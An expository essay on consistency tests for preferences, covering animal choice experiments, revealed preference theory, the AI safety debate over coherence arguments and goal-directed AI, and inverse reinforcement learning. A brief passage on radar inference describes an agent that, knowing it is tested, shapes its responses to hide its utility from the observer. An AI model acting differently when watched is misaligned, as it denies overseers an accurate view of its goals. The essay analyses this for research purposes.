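In the condition without decoys, the extra food arrived once in every block of trials, whatever the bird did. By a rough calculation from the amounts involved, birds in the high-intake treatment got about a third more food per block. The extra food alone weakened their preference for the large reward. The preference also weakened when real decoys supplied the difference in food, which is the opposite of what the psychological theories predicted. When the experimenters added food so that both treatments provided the same amount, the effect disappeared.

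The birds in the two decoy groups also chose from menus of two and three options, so Schuck-Paim and colleagues could test the constant-ratio rule and regularity in two ways. First, they compared two-option choices from one treatment with three-option choices from the other, which changed both the menu and the diet. In the birds whose intake differed, this comparison showed one violation of regularity (p = 0.049) and one of the constant-ratio rule (p = 0.039). Second, they compared menus within a single treatment, where the diet was the same and the only change was whether the decoy's key was lit at the moment of choice. None of these within-treatment comparisons showed a significant difference in either group.

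With six birds in a group, an experiment can easily miss a moderate effect, and the key result with real decoys falls just short of the usual significance threshold. The argument also requires that the decoys affected one group more than the other. Schuck-Paim and colleagues didn't report a direct test of this, and finding p = 0.06 in one group and p = 0.68 in the other doesn't establish it. Their case is stronger than it would be on these p-values alone because other results are also consistent with an effect of hunger. In the birds whose intake differed, the preference for the large reward grew faster over a session in the low-intake treatment (p = 0.006), as it should if hunger was building up. These birds were also slower to start pecking when they had eaten more (p = 0.003). Neither difference was significant in the birds whose intake was equal.

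Equalizing intake means feeding every bird up to the higher level, and decoys may only influence hungry starlings. The comparisons within treatments help address this possibility because they include birds in the low-intake treatment that received no extra food. Lighting the decoy's key made no detectable difference to those birds either.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that food is worth less to a bird that already has plenty, and that birds choose the poorer option more often when they lose less by doing so. For example, if the benefit of food is the square root of a bird's reserves, gaining 5 units instead of 2 adds an extra 0.41 when the bird has reserves of 10 units, but only 0.23 when it has 40. The bird ranks the options in the same order either way, but it has less reason to avoid mistakes when it is well fed.

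### Rereading the jays and hummingbirds

The same explanation may apply to the jays. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that the group with a choice of one or three raisins had collected about 62 by the time of the final test, and the other group only 25. The jays with smaller hoards had more to gain from three raisins and more reason to take a risk for them. This difference in food is much larger than the one that shifted the starlings' preferences, and it favours the choice the jays made. The original result is therefore poor evidence that the jays judged options by comparing them with earlier ones. Hunger hasn't been shown to be the cause either, because nobody varied the jays' hoards while keeping their past menus the same.

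For the hummingbirds, the difference is smaller. If a bird gives 20 percent of its visits to a decoy yielding 59.5 joules per second and splits the rest 60 to 40 in favour of the competitor, it gains about 82 joules per second on average. That is 6 or 7 percent less than the roughly 88 it would gain by visiting only the two better flowers. A hungrier bird might then concentrate on the richest flower, the competitor, which would fit the unexpected direction of the shift. But wild birds can make up for poorer flowers by feeding more often, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues say that researchers would need to check the intervals between feeding bouts, as well as the balance of sugar and water, before deciding whether hunger explains the shift.

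Explaining results like this after the fact is risky, because someone who can invoke hunger for a shift in either direction can explain any violation. Hunger made these starlings more patient, but in other experiments hungry animals were more impulsive, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues accept that the direction is hard to predict. In the starling experiment, the condition without decoys measured the effect of food separately, so the results could have contradicted the hunger explanation. The jay and hummingbird experiments had no such condition, so their violations remain unexplained for now.

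Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that state explains every inconsistency in animal choice. They accept that animals may use rules of thumb that work well in most natural situations but badly in some experiments, and that some of these rules may involve comparing options.

### When the third option supplies the same food

An experimenter can also avoid the problem by making every option equally nourishing. Hurly and Oseen (1999) did this with wild hummingbirds, varying only how much the nectar in a flower fluctuated. The birds preferred a constant supply to a variable one when offered two flowers, but switched to the slightly variable one when offered a constant, a slightly variable and a highly variable flower together, which breaks regularity. Average intake is therefore not an obvious explanation for the switch.

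Bateson (2002), in *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, tried to reproduce this with eight starlings. One key always paid 4 pellets. Another paid 2 or 8, and a third paid 1 or 10, with the smaller amount twice as likely in each case. All three keys averaged 4 pellets, so adding a key didn't change how much food a bird could expect. Each bird made about 90 analysed choices from each pair of keys and from all three together.

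Overall, the starlings violated neither transitivity nor regularity. But their preference for the favourite key over the second favourite was relatively stronger when all three keys were available, which breaks the constant-ratio rule. This effect is harder to attribute to hunger, but it is also weaker evidence against a utility function, because a mixture of rankings can produce it. The preferences were often weak, and only 8 of the 24 comparisons between pairs, counting each bird separately, differed significantly from chance. With preferences this weak, the result depends heavily on how one identifies the favourite, because picking it from the three-key choices would by itself make the preference in those choices look stronger.

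In a larger starling experiment, published in 2013, the birds' choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity and IIA. Researchers trained the birds on either five options that differed in delay or six that differed in the probability of a reward, then let them choose from various menus of two and three. Training on the whole set first is a good way to keep the birds' diet from varying with the menu. However, options that differ in only one respect cannot include an asymmetrically dominated decoy, which is the most likely cause of a violation. A 10-second delay is worse than a 5-second delay and better than a 20-second one, and there is no second feature that could change that order.

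Experience with other options can still affect how much a starling values an option. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, birds learned about two options with the same 10-second delay, one that ranked below its alternative in training and one that ranked above. When offered both, the starlings chose the higher-ranked one 69.7 percent of the time (p = 0.002). Because a bird is in a single state when it chooses, its hunger at that moment cannot explain a preference between equal delays, although its hunger during training might. The starlings also responded to the delay itself, choosing a 5-second option over the higher-ranked 10-second option about 80 percent of the time.

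This result doesn't violate alpha or regularity. A bird may consistently prefer one coloured key to another, and a utility function over keys can represent that. But the result would mislead an observer who assumed that a key's utility depends only on its delay. In *Choosing fast and simply*, Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020) found that the time a starling takes to respond to an option presented alone accurately predicts its preference when it has a choice. They conclude that starlings do not construct their preferences at the moment of choice. If so, comparisons with other options can influence what a bird learns about an option, but the bird has already valued the option before it has to choose.

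The evidence from monkeys is mixed. The two monkeys that traded juices kept their preferences when the number of bundles changed, but the test only checked which bundle they chose more often, so it would not have detected a shift from 60 to 75 percent. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) cites a study that found a decoy effect in rhesus monkeys on a perceptual task. Hunger seems an unlikely cause of that effect, but a perceptual error reveals little about an animal's preferences.

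### A food the animal cannot reach

A *phantom decoy* is an attractive option that the agent can detect but cannot choose. An agent that maximizes a utility function over the available options should therefore ignore it. In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026) tested this with wild swamp wallabies in an Australian national park.

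The experimenters mixed ground rabbit pellets, hay and sugar into three foods. Wallabies liked two of them, the target and the competitor, about equally. The third food had as much carbohydrate as the target and 2.8 times as much nitrogen, and wallabies preferred it to each of the others when offered the two together. At each of 45 plots, cameras recorded which food a wallaby ate first. On the first two days, the animals could eat all the foods at their plot. On the third day, the experimenters covered the preferred food with wire mesh, so that wallabies could smell it but not eat it. Other treatments offered only the target and the competitor, or left all three foods open.

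The phantom decoy appeared to shift some wallabies' choices from the target to the competitor. Jarvis and colleagues compare this to reactance in people, who choose something quite different when they cannot have what they want. By contrast, phantom decoys have shifted choices towards the target in captive capuchins, honeybees, cats and frogs.

The evidence that the wallabies responded to the phantom is weak. The shares of the target and the competitor did not differ significantly between treatments (p = 0.284). Jarvis and colleagues argue that opposite changes by individuals can cancel out in group totals, so they also compared visits to the same plot. The choice at a plot was more likely to switch in the phantom treatment if a wallaby had eaten the target there, rather than the competitor, when only two foods were on offer (p = 0.044).

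But this could happen without any decoy effect. If wallabies choose the competitor 70 percent of the time under every treatment, and each visit is independent of the last, then 70 percent of plots where the target was chosen first will switch, compared with only 30 percent of plots where the competitor was chosen first. A better test would compare the number of switches from target to competitor with the number in the other direction. The original test also treats each plot as one individual, though different wallabies may have visited the same plot.

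Diet is a problem here too. Wallabies in the phantom treatment had been able to eat the richer food for two days, while those in the two-food treatment had not. The portions were small for an animal of 13 to 17 kilograms, so hunger may not have changed much, but the phantom group had learned to expect something better at that plot.

When all three foods were available, wallabies ate the best food first on only 8 visits, fewer than for either of the others, although they preferred it in pairwise trials both before and after the main experiment. Under regularity, neither the target nor the competitor can have a larger share of first choices among three foods than it has against the best food alone. In the later pairwise trials, the upper ends of the 95 percent intervals for these shares are about 42 and 30 percent, so the two foods together should have accounted for at most about 72 percent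 of first choices. They accounted for at least 75 percent. Near the middle of those intervals, the limit would be closer to 30 percent.

This result points to a larger violation of regularity than the phantom does, but it is not a formal test, because there were so few visits and the pair trials were held at a different time. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that three foods were too many for the wallabies to process in a forest full of other smells. If that is right, the wallabies may have valued the foods as before but been unable to tell them apart.

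### Three odours in a dish

The clearest violation of regularity that diet cannot explain comes from *C. elegans*, the worm that behaved consistently when dividing its feeding between two bacteria. Iwanir and colleagues placed 100 to 200 worms at a time in the centre of a dish, with a drop of a different attractive chemical in each direction. A paralysing agent in each drop held the worms that reached it, and the researchers counted them after about an hour. The worms had no training, so they had no chance to eat different diets beforehand. They were genetically identical, grew up in the same conditions and went without food for the same short period before every test.

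When the third drop was a neutral liquid, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When it was trimethylthiazole, about twice as many went to diacetyl as to isoamyl alcohol, and only around 10 percent chose trimethylthiazole. The change breaks the constant-ratio rule and also reverses the order of preference. In a separate comparison with a dish that held only two odours, adding trimethylthiazole raised diacetyl's share to more than half, which breaks regularity. Both results were statistically significant over six days of experiments.

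Each worm chose only once, so these are frequencies for a population. With budgets, averages could make inconsistent individuals look consistent. Here, differences between worms cannot explain the result. If each worm had followed its own fixed ranking of the three odours, adding trimethylthiazole could not have raised diacetyl's share. At least some worms must have gone to diacetyl because trimethylthiazole was in the dish.

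The same chemicals also produced a cycle. In pairs, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Different tastes in different worms could explain this, as in Condorcet's paradox. To check, Iwanir and colleagues retested the minority that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. These worms now significantly preferred diacetyl, so their first choice did not reflect a stable taste for trimethylthiazole.

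Such cycles are rare. Iwanir and colleagues found this one by testing 378 pairs of options, which were different chemicals at various doses, and then adjusting the doses. In more than 85 percent of the pairs, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more strongly when each was offered alone. Of the 243 triples of different chemicals that they could classify with confidence, only 3 percent were fully intransitive. An observer who assumed a single ranking would usually predict a worm's choice between two odours correctly.

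The failures seem to begin in the worm's sense of smell. Trimethylthiazole normally attracts worms but repels them when the air contains a moderate amount of diacetyl. A background of trimethylthiazole does not change their attraction to diacetyl. When the two compete in the same dish, diacetyl therefore has an advantage that can't be predicted from how attractive each odour is alone. Trimethylthiazole has a milder effect on the response to isoamyl alcohol. Iwanir and colleagues used this difference to design the test with three odours, so they had predicted the reversal.

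They traced much of the interference to AWA, a pair of sensory neurons that responds to both diacetyl and trimethylthiazole. These neurons responded less to either chemical when the other was in the background. In mutant worms without the diacetyl receptor on these neurons, trimethylthiazole remained attractive even when diacetyl was present. Cycles and weaker violations of transitivity were also more common among triples of only odours than among triples that included a taste, as expected if these violations arise when options share sensors.

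Unlike the starlings' diet, this interference is part of how the worm chooses, so equal feeding would not remove it. One could still restore consistency by treating isoamyl alcohol as a different option when the air also smells of trimethylthiazole. But an observer who assigned utilities to the odours from choices between pairs would predict that most worms go to isoamyl alcohol even with trimethylthiazole in the dish, whereas most go to diacetyl.

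## What a passed test establishes

An agent that passes a consistency test has made choices that some utility function could have produced, given the options as the experimenter described them. Usually many functions could have produced those choices, and they may rank the same two things differently.

### Many functions for one record

Suppose the fruit buyer has the same two budgets as before, with 8 coins each time. Apples cost 1 coin and oranges 2 on the first occasion, and the prices swap on the second. This time the buyer chooses 6 apples and 1 orange, then 1 apple and 6 oranges. Each bundle costs 8 coins when bought but would have cost 13 on the other occasion. The buyer could therefore never choose between the two bundles, so neither is revealed preferred to the other, and the record satisfies GARP.

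With both λs equal to 1, Afriat's inequalities become u_2 ≤ u_1 + 5 and u_1 ≤ u_2 + 5, so any two utilities that differ by no more than 5 will do. If we set u_1 = 0 and u_2 = 4, the agent prefers the bundle with more oranges. If we set u_1 = 4 and u_2 = 0, it prefers the one with more apples. Extending each solution to other bundles gives two utility functions for a apples and o oranges:

- the smaller of a + 2o − 8 and 2a + o − 4, which ranks the second bundle higher
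- the smaller of a + 2o − 4 and 2a + o − 8, which ranks the first bundle higher.

Both functions rationalize the two purchases, but they predict different choices at other prices and budgets. If the agent has 7 coins and each fruit costs 1 coin, the first function predicts 1½ apples and 5½ oranges, and the second predicts 5½ apples and 1½ oranges. Using GARP alone, an observer could predict only that the agent will buy between 1 and 6 apples, a range that covers five sevenths of the budget line.

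A third purchase may not show which of the two earlier bundles the agent prefers. If it spends its 7 coins on 5 apples and 2 oranges, we learn only that it likes this bundle at least as much as each earlier one, since either would also have cost 7. Offering it a choice between just the two earlier bundles would help, but we would have to ask separately about every other pair that its purchases leave unranked.

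This problem is more serious than the arbitrary scale of ordinal utility, because some of the utility functions that fit the observed choices rank bundles differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) recommends estimating a set of utility functions because any increasing transformation of a utility function fits the same choices. But such transformations preserve the ranking of bundles, so if they were the only ambiguity, a single estimate would be enough to predict choices between bundles. The differences in ranking are a better reason to report a set.

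To get a single function, an observer can fix its mathematical form in advance. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) does this with an algorithm called PEARL. It starts with a guess at the function's parameters and computes the cheapest bundle that, under that guess, is at least as good as the one the consumer bought. If that bundle costs less than the one bought, the guess is wrong, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. In simulations without noise, it recovered the true parameters when it started with the right form.

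The functional form can determine preferences that the choices leave open. The formula that Katzen and colleagues fitted to the worms' choices matches the two fruit purchases exactly, but only if it gives apples and oranges equal weight (with ρ about 0.61). With those values, the agent is indifferent between the two bundles. That indifference follows from the choice of formula, since the purchases support it no more than they support a preference for either bundle.

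PEARL also checks whether the data satisfy GARP before it fits a function. If they fail, Grześkiewicz adjusts them using Afriat's efficiency index and fits a function to the adjusted data, so a failed test does not stop the inference.

### Testing a radar before inferring its utility

Krishnamurthy and his co-authors have built a research programme on testing whether an agent has a utility function before inferring it. Their main example is a radar that adapts to what it detects, for instance by changing its waveform or how long it watches a target. An observer flies a drone or sends out signals and records how the radar responds. The observer treats the drone's manoeuvres as prices and the radar's responses as bundles. If Afriat's inequalities have a solution, the observer concludes that the radar is maximizing a utility function, computes the set of functions that fit, and uses it to predict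 the radar's future responses.

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019), an earlier paper on the same idea, describes this approach as more general than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it doesn't assume optimization. The approach is also active, since the radar's observer can choose its next action to learn more.

But the approach also makes the demanding assumption that the observer knows which quantities the radar is choosing and what limits its choice. Krishnamurthy allows limits more complicated than a budget line, but the observer still has to know them. An observer can read a shopper's prices off the shelf, but has to work out a radar's constraints from engineering knowledge. If the observer gets them wrong, the radar may pass the test even though the test assumes a different problem from the one the radar faced.

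The test also relies on the usual assumption that more is better, or at least that some slightly different response would always be better if the radar's constraints allowed it. Ordinary IRL lacks this assumption, so a constant reward fits every policy.

Even when these assumptions hold, passing shows only that some utility function of the right kind could have produced the radar's observed responses, not that the radar has a utility function in any deeper sense. Krishnamurthy calls any agent that meets this condition a utility maximizer. A fruit buyer who picks at random on the two budgets passes GARP 8 times out of 9, and each time it counts as a utility maximizer. The method will then compute a set of utility functions for the buyer, as it would for an agent with real preferences, but the set is guaranteed to contain the agent's true function only if the agent has one.

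Krishnamurthy treats part of this problem as one of experimental design. For responses measured with error, he replaces the exact test with a statistical one and considers how to choose the drone's manoeuvres so that an agent that isn't maximizing anything is less likely to pass. He also considers the case where the radar's designer wants it to hide its utility from the observer. An agent that knows about the test may choose its responses partly for their effect on the observer, which makes them a poor guide to what it would do unobserved.

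### When the observer cannot see what the agent knows

An economist can see the same prices as a shopper, but in many decisions the agent acts on information that the observer never gets. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time* (Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2020) studies agents that collect noisy evidence about an unknown fact, at a cost for each further observation, until they decide to stop and act. The observer sees neither the evidence nor how reliable it was.

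Suppose inspectors check machines, half of which are faulty. Each inspector takes as many readings as it likes and then declares the machine sound or faulty. The observer knows what each inspector declared and later learns the machine's actual condition.

The first set of conditions rules out inspectors that could do better by reversing one of their declarations. Suppose an inspector is right about 80 percent of sound machines and 80 percent of faulty ones, and 20 percent of the machines it declares sound are faulty. Let F be its loss from passing a faulty machine and S its loss from rejecting a sound one. When it declares a machine sound, its average loss is 0.2F. Declaring the machine faulty would have given an average loss of 0.8S, so F can be at most 4S. By the same reasoning, the machines it declares faulty show that S can be at most 4F. The inspector may therefore consider passing a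 faulty machine anywhere from a quarter as bad to four times as bad as rejecting a sound one. Watching more inspections will not narrow this range, because the calculation already uses exact frequencies.

The second set of conditions compares inspectors with each other. Suppose a second inspector is right 90 percent of the time, and each inspector minds both kinds of error equally. If the less accurate inspector minded errors more, the two could reduce their total loss from errors by swapping information, because the one who minded errors more would then make fewer of them. The conditions rule this out, so the more accurate inspector must mind errors at least as much as the other.

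This conclusion depends heavily on what the observer assumes about the inspectors. Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak assume that all agents start with the same beliefs, face the same penalty for waiting and get equally reliable evidence. If the second inspector has better instruments, the observer will mistake that inspector's accuracy for greater concern about errors. The observer must also know the agents' starting beliefs, the truth in each case, and how often each agent takes each final action. Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak first treat these frequencies as exact, then give bounds on the test's error rates for a limited number of trials.

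The method also needs at least two agents with different costs. A single inspector's behaviour can't be compared with anything, just like the choices of a shopper who always faces the same prices.

Passing this test establishes only that no agent in the group would do better by adopting another's strategy, a property Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak call relative optimality. Suppose one inspector does best with about 10 readings per machine and the other with about 20, and each does worse the further it is from its best number. If they take 8 and 16, both are making a mistake, but neither would gain by copying the other, so they pass.

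In a simulation with three optimal agents and 100,000 trials each, the true costs of error lay inside the computed region. Every other set of costs in that region explained the agents' behaviour equally well. The simulation is a useful check on the mathematics, but it didn't measure how often agents that were optimizing nothing would have passed.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) study the opposite problem, in which the observer knows the agent's utilities and wants to infer the agent's cost of attention. They show that Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean's test for this problem is a special case of inequalities like Afriat's. More accurate information plays the role of a larger bundle of goods, since it never lowers the utility that an agent can expect.

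Together, these papers show how much the inference depends on outside knowledge. An inspector that makes many errors may not mind them much, or may find readings expensive. To learn how much it minds errors, an observer has to know or assume something about how expensive it finds readings, and vice versa.

### The last apple

Sen describes a dinner guest who would like an apple but declines because only one is left in the basket. She would have taken one if there had been two. She chooses an apple from the larger menu but nothing from the smaller one, which violates alpha because the apple is available on both. In another case, a guest wants a large slice of cake but thinks it rude to take the largest. From three slices, the guest takes the middle-sized one. If somebody else has taken the largest, the guest takes the smallest.

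Neither guest seems confused. The first cares about leaving something for others, and the experimenter's description of the options leaves this out. If we treat "an apple, leaving one behind" and "the last apple" as different options, her choices are consistent again. A utility function that assigns 3 to an apple with one left behind, 2 to taking nothing, and 1 to the last apple rationalizes both choices.

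Unlimited redescription would make the test useless, however. If an option's description always includes the whole menu, "an apple from a basket of two" and "an apple from a basket of one" are different options. No option then appears on more than one menu, so alpha never applies and every agent passes.

One way to prevent this is to test whether the new description predicts other choices. If politeness explains why the guest declined the last apple, she should take it when she is eating alone or knows the host has more in the kitchen. If she still declines, politeness was the wrong explanation. Similarly, the starling researchers varied the birds' food separately from the menu to see whether hunger could explain a change in preference.

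Such checks let us test the redescription against evidence, but they don't remove Sen's difficulty. We can't tell from the guest's two choices that we should vary whether she is alone rather than the colour of the basket. We think of it because we already know something about manners. Whether an agent passes or fails therefore always depends partly on a judgement about which differences between options matter to the agent.

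### A utility function for any behaviour

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that any behaviour can be described as maximizing expected utility. He is responding to "coherence arguments", which hold that if an agent departs from expected utility theory, some other strategy beats the one it is following. Some people concluded from these arguments that advanced AI systems would pursue goals in a worrying sense, by acquiring resources and steering the world towards particular outcomes. Shah replies that being describable as an expected utility maximizer does not imply this, because an agent that does neither also fits the description.

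A history is everything that has happened up to some moment. For any agent, we can define a utility function that, after each possible history, gives 1 to the action the agent would choose and 0 to every other action. The agent maximizes this function whatever it does, even if it is a robot that only twitches on the floor. The robot need not be trying to twitch as much as possible, and it wouldn't protect itself in order to keep twitching.

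By the same construction, the stamp collector in the money pump need not be irrational, since the collector may want to hold those stamps in that order. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited her, since she wanted to spend time in Paris.

Shah's argument works for the same reason that unlimited redescription makes alpha useless. A complete history never occurs twice, so no two choices can contradict each other. GARP avoids this by treating a bundle of 2 apples and 3 oranges as the same option whenever the agent buys it. Choices can violate GARP because the experimenter has assumed that the agent cares only about quantities of fruit and prefers more to less.

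*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* bases a reply on this. It argues that coherence concerns whether an agent maximizes utility over some specific kind of thing, not whether some utility function over anything at all would fit. The post's theorem considers only the final state of the world, and it has content mainly when an agent acts early to influence that state. Suppose an agent spends two coins going from one room to another and back. If it cares only about where it ends up and how many coins it has left, and prefers more coins, it should have stayed where it was. An agent that enjoys walking has no reason to stay put, but its enjoyment is not a fact about the final state.

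An observer may also know more than one sequence of actions. With a computer program, the observer can often restore an earlier state and see what the program would have done if offered something else. This makes consistency much easier to test, since neither hunger nor learning from the earlier choice can explain a difference. It doesn't defeat the construction by itself, because Shah's utility function covers every possible history, including those the agent never lived through, and the menu on offer is part of the history. The observer also has to assume that an option is worth the same to the agent whichever menu it appears on. The polite guest would violate that assumption even if we could restore her to the start of dinner before each choice.

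Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with Shah but finds the question more complicated than Shah's post suggests, which seems right. Shah has shown that the claim that an agent maximizes some utility function does not, alone, imply anything about its behaviour. This doesn't make consistency tests uninformative, because an agent can fail a test with a fixed set of options. How much a pass establishes depends on how many kinds of behaviour the description of the options rules out.

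### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour is compatible with maximizing some utility function, but she denies that this makes coherence irrelevant to what an agent will do. She points out that a condition can make some behaviours much more likely than others without ruling any out. She also distinguishes an agent whose behaviour can be rationalized from one whose actual preferences are coherent.

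Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount in return for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could rationalize this by supposing that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these differently from one decision to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

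Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, and the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving for now, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over. Two agents could likewise pass a consistency test with identical choices, and only one of them might keep choosing that way.

Grace describes three ways agents could be pushed towards coherence: an agent might revise its own preferences, its designers or a selection process might favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. A training process that scores agents on their final results would penalize one that spent its resources repeatedly returning to the same state. Grace expects the resulting agents to resemble the originals with fewer conflicts. An agent that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue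 balls and sometimes for fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to prefer some exact sequence of trades. If so, greater coherence would usually make agents more effective at pursuing goals.

The argument gives reasons to expect a tendency of unknown strength. Grace calls the link to goal-directed behaviour a guess. She notes that humans still violate expected utility theory in Allais's examples, although any such pressure has had a very long time to act on them. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that the theorems people usually cite don't establish the pressure. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker offers bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes that an agent that violates certain axioms can't be represented as maximizing expected utility, but not that the agent loses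 anything by violating them.

Grace can accept this, because her argument needs only that some inconsistencies leave an agent worse off in practice, and the gym membership is a plausible case. But it also needs the agent to have something inside it that conflicts. She concedes that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to an agent with no preferences beyond a tendency to act in certain ways. AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, also grants in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. So a passed test doesn't show whether the pressure is real or what its target is. To learn either, an observer would need to know how the agent produces its choices.

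### A mental state or a pattern of choice

The couples Grace describes have desires that are not evident from their parked cars. Philosophers of economics disagree about whether a preference is something like those desires or only a pattern in an agent's choices.

Daniel Hausman defends the mental reading. On his account, a preference is an agent's overall comparison of the alternatives, which combines with its beliefs to produce a choice. He argues that preferences can't simply be choices, because the same preferences lead to different choices when beliefs differ. Suppose a shopper buys decaffeinated coffee that the shop has mislabelled as ordinary. Her purchase doesn't show that she prefers decaffeinated coffee, but we can't tell this without knowing what she believed.

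Johanna Thoma defends the behavioural reading against this argument. She accepts that economists must consider an agent's beliefs when describing its options. The shopper was choosing between what she took to be ordinary coffee and whatever else was on the shelf. But Thoma argues that this limited use of mental states doesn't require us to treat preferences as mental states too. Even when we describe the options as the agent sees them, its preferences can still be a pattern in its choices.

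Thoma's reply seems to answer the charge that the behavioural reading is incoherent, but it means that behaviour alone can't determine how the options should be described, as the polite guest also showed. The readings differ more sharply about agents such as the worm without a sense of smell, which would pass GARP by dividing its feeding evenly. If it did so across all the relevant budgets, it would prefer a mixture of the two foods on the behavioural reading, but on the mental reading it would still have no preference between foods it can't tell apart.

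We can predict how much of each food the worm will eat at new densities without deciding between these readings. The difference matters if we want to know whether providing both foods would benefit the worm.

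## From a utility over options to a reward in a sequential task

In most of the experiments so far, the agent picked a bundle or a food and got it, and nothing further depended on the choice. But many actions matter mainly for what they lead to. A driver who turns onto a slow road may like the view, or may be heading for the motorway at the far end. An observer who sees only the turn can't tell how much the driver values the road itself rather than where it leads.

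Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to separate the two by inferring a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Google researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

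An observer who infers a reward also has to know the agent's decision rule, the procedure that turns a reward function into actions. We assume for now that the observer knows it, because much remains uncertain even then.

### States, actions and discounting

IRL usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy gives the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

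The agent tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Write V(s) for the most that the agent can expect from state s onwards. The value of taking action a there is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads. In any one state, the available actions form a menu and Q is a utility function over them. An agent that maximizes exactly takes an action with the highest Q.

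An observer who only wanted to predict the agent in the same surroundings could stop at Q or copy the policy. But Q depends on the surroundings, so it changes when a road closes. The observer hopes that the reward stays the same and can be used to work out what the agent will do after the change. Economists infer preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and so has little experience from which to predict the effect of lower taxes. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute how owners would respond to a different one.

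### What one environment reveals

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, worked out which rewards are compatible with a given policy when the agent maximizes exactly. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

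(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state, and multiplying it by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the value of each state to an agent that follows π. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The condition therefore holds when, from every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the policy as under any other action.

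If every state has the same reward, every state also has the same value, so the left-hand side is zero for every policy and every policy is optimal. Amin and Singh point out that further experiments can't rule out this solution, because an agent with no preferences might act exactly like one that has them. A method guaranteed to identify indifferent agents would therefore misclassify some agents that have preferences. For this reason, they require an IRL method to succeed only when the true reward isn't constant, which assumes from the start that the agent has preferences.

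They also set aside the zero point and unit of the reward, which are as arbitrary as those of a cardinal utility function. A more serious ambiguity remains if, for example, an agent can move between three places, A, B and C, each one step from the others, and always goes to C and stays there. This shows that C has the highest reward, or ties for it, but not whether the agent would rather be in A or B if it couldn't reach C.

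### Two places and a door

The ambiguity is larger when rewards can depend on actions as well as states. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this change, called potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policy the same because the extra terms cancel. The agent gains γΦ of a state when it arrives there and loses Φ of that state on the next step, which is the same amount after discounting. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions cannot affect it.

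For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can be in one of two places, A and B, joined by a door. At each step it can stay where it is or go through the door. It gets a reward of 1 for each step that it stays in B and 0 otherwise. We then shape this reward with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Q, true reward | Q, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
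| Go from A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

Under either reward, the best policy is to go to B and stay there. Staying in A for a step reduces the return by 0.9 under both rewards, and leaving B reduces it by 1.9. But the rewards suggest quite different motives. One suggests an agent that enjoys being in B, while the other suggests an agent that gets nothing from being there, enjoys moving from A to B, and dislikes moving back too much to repeat the trip.

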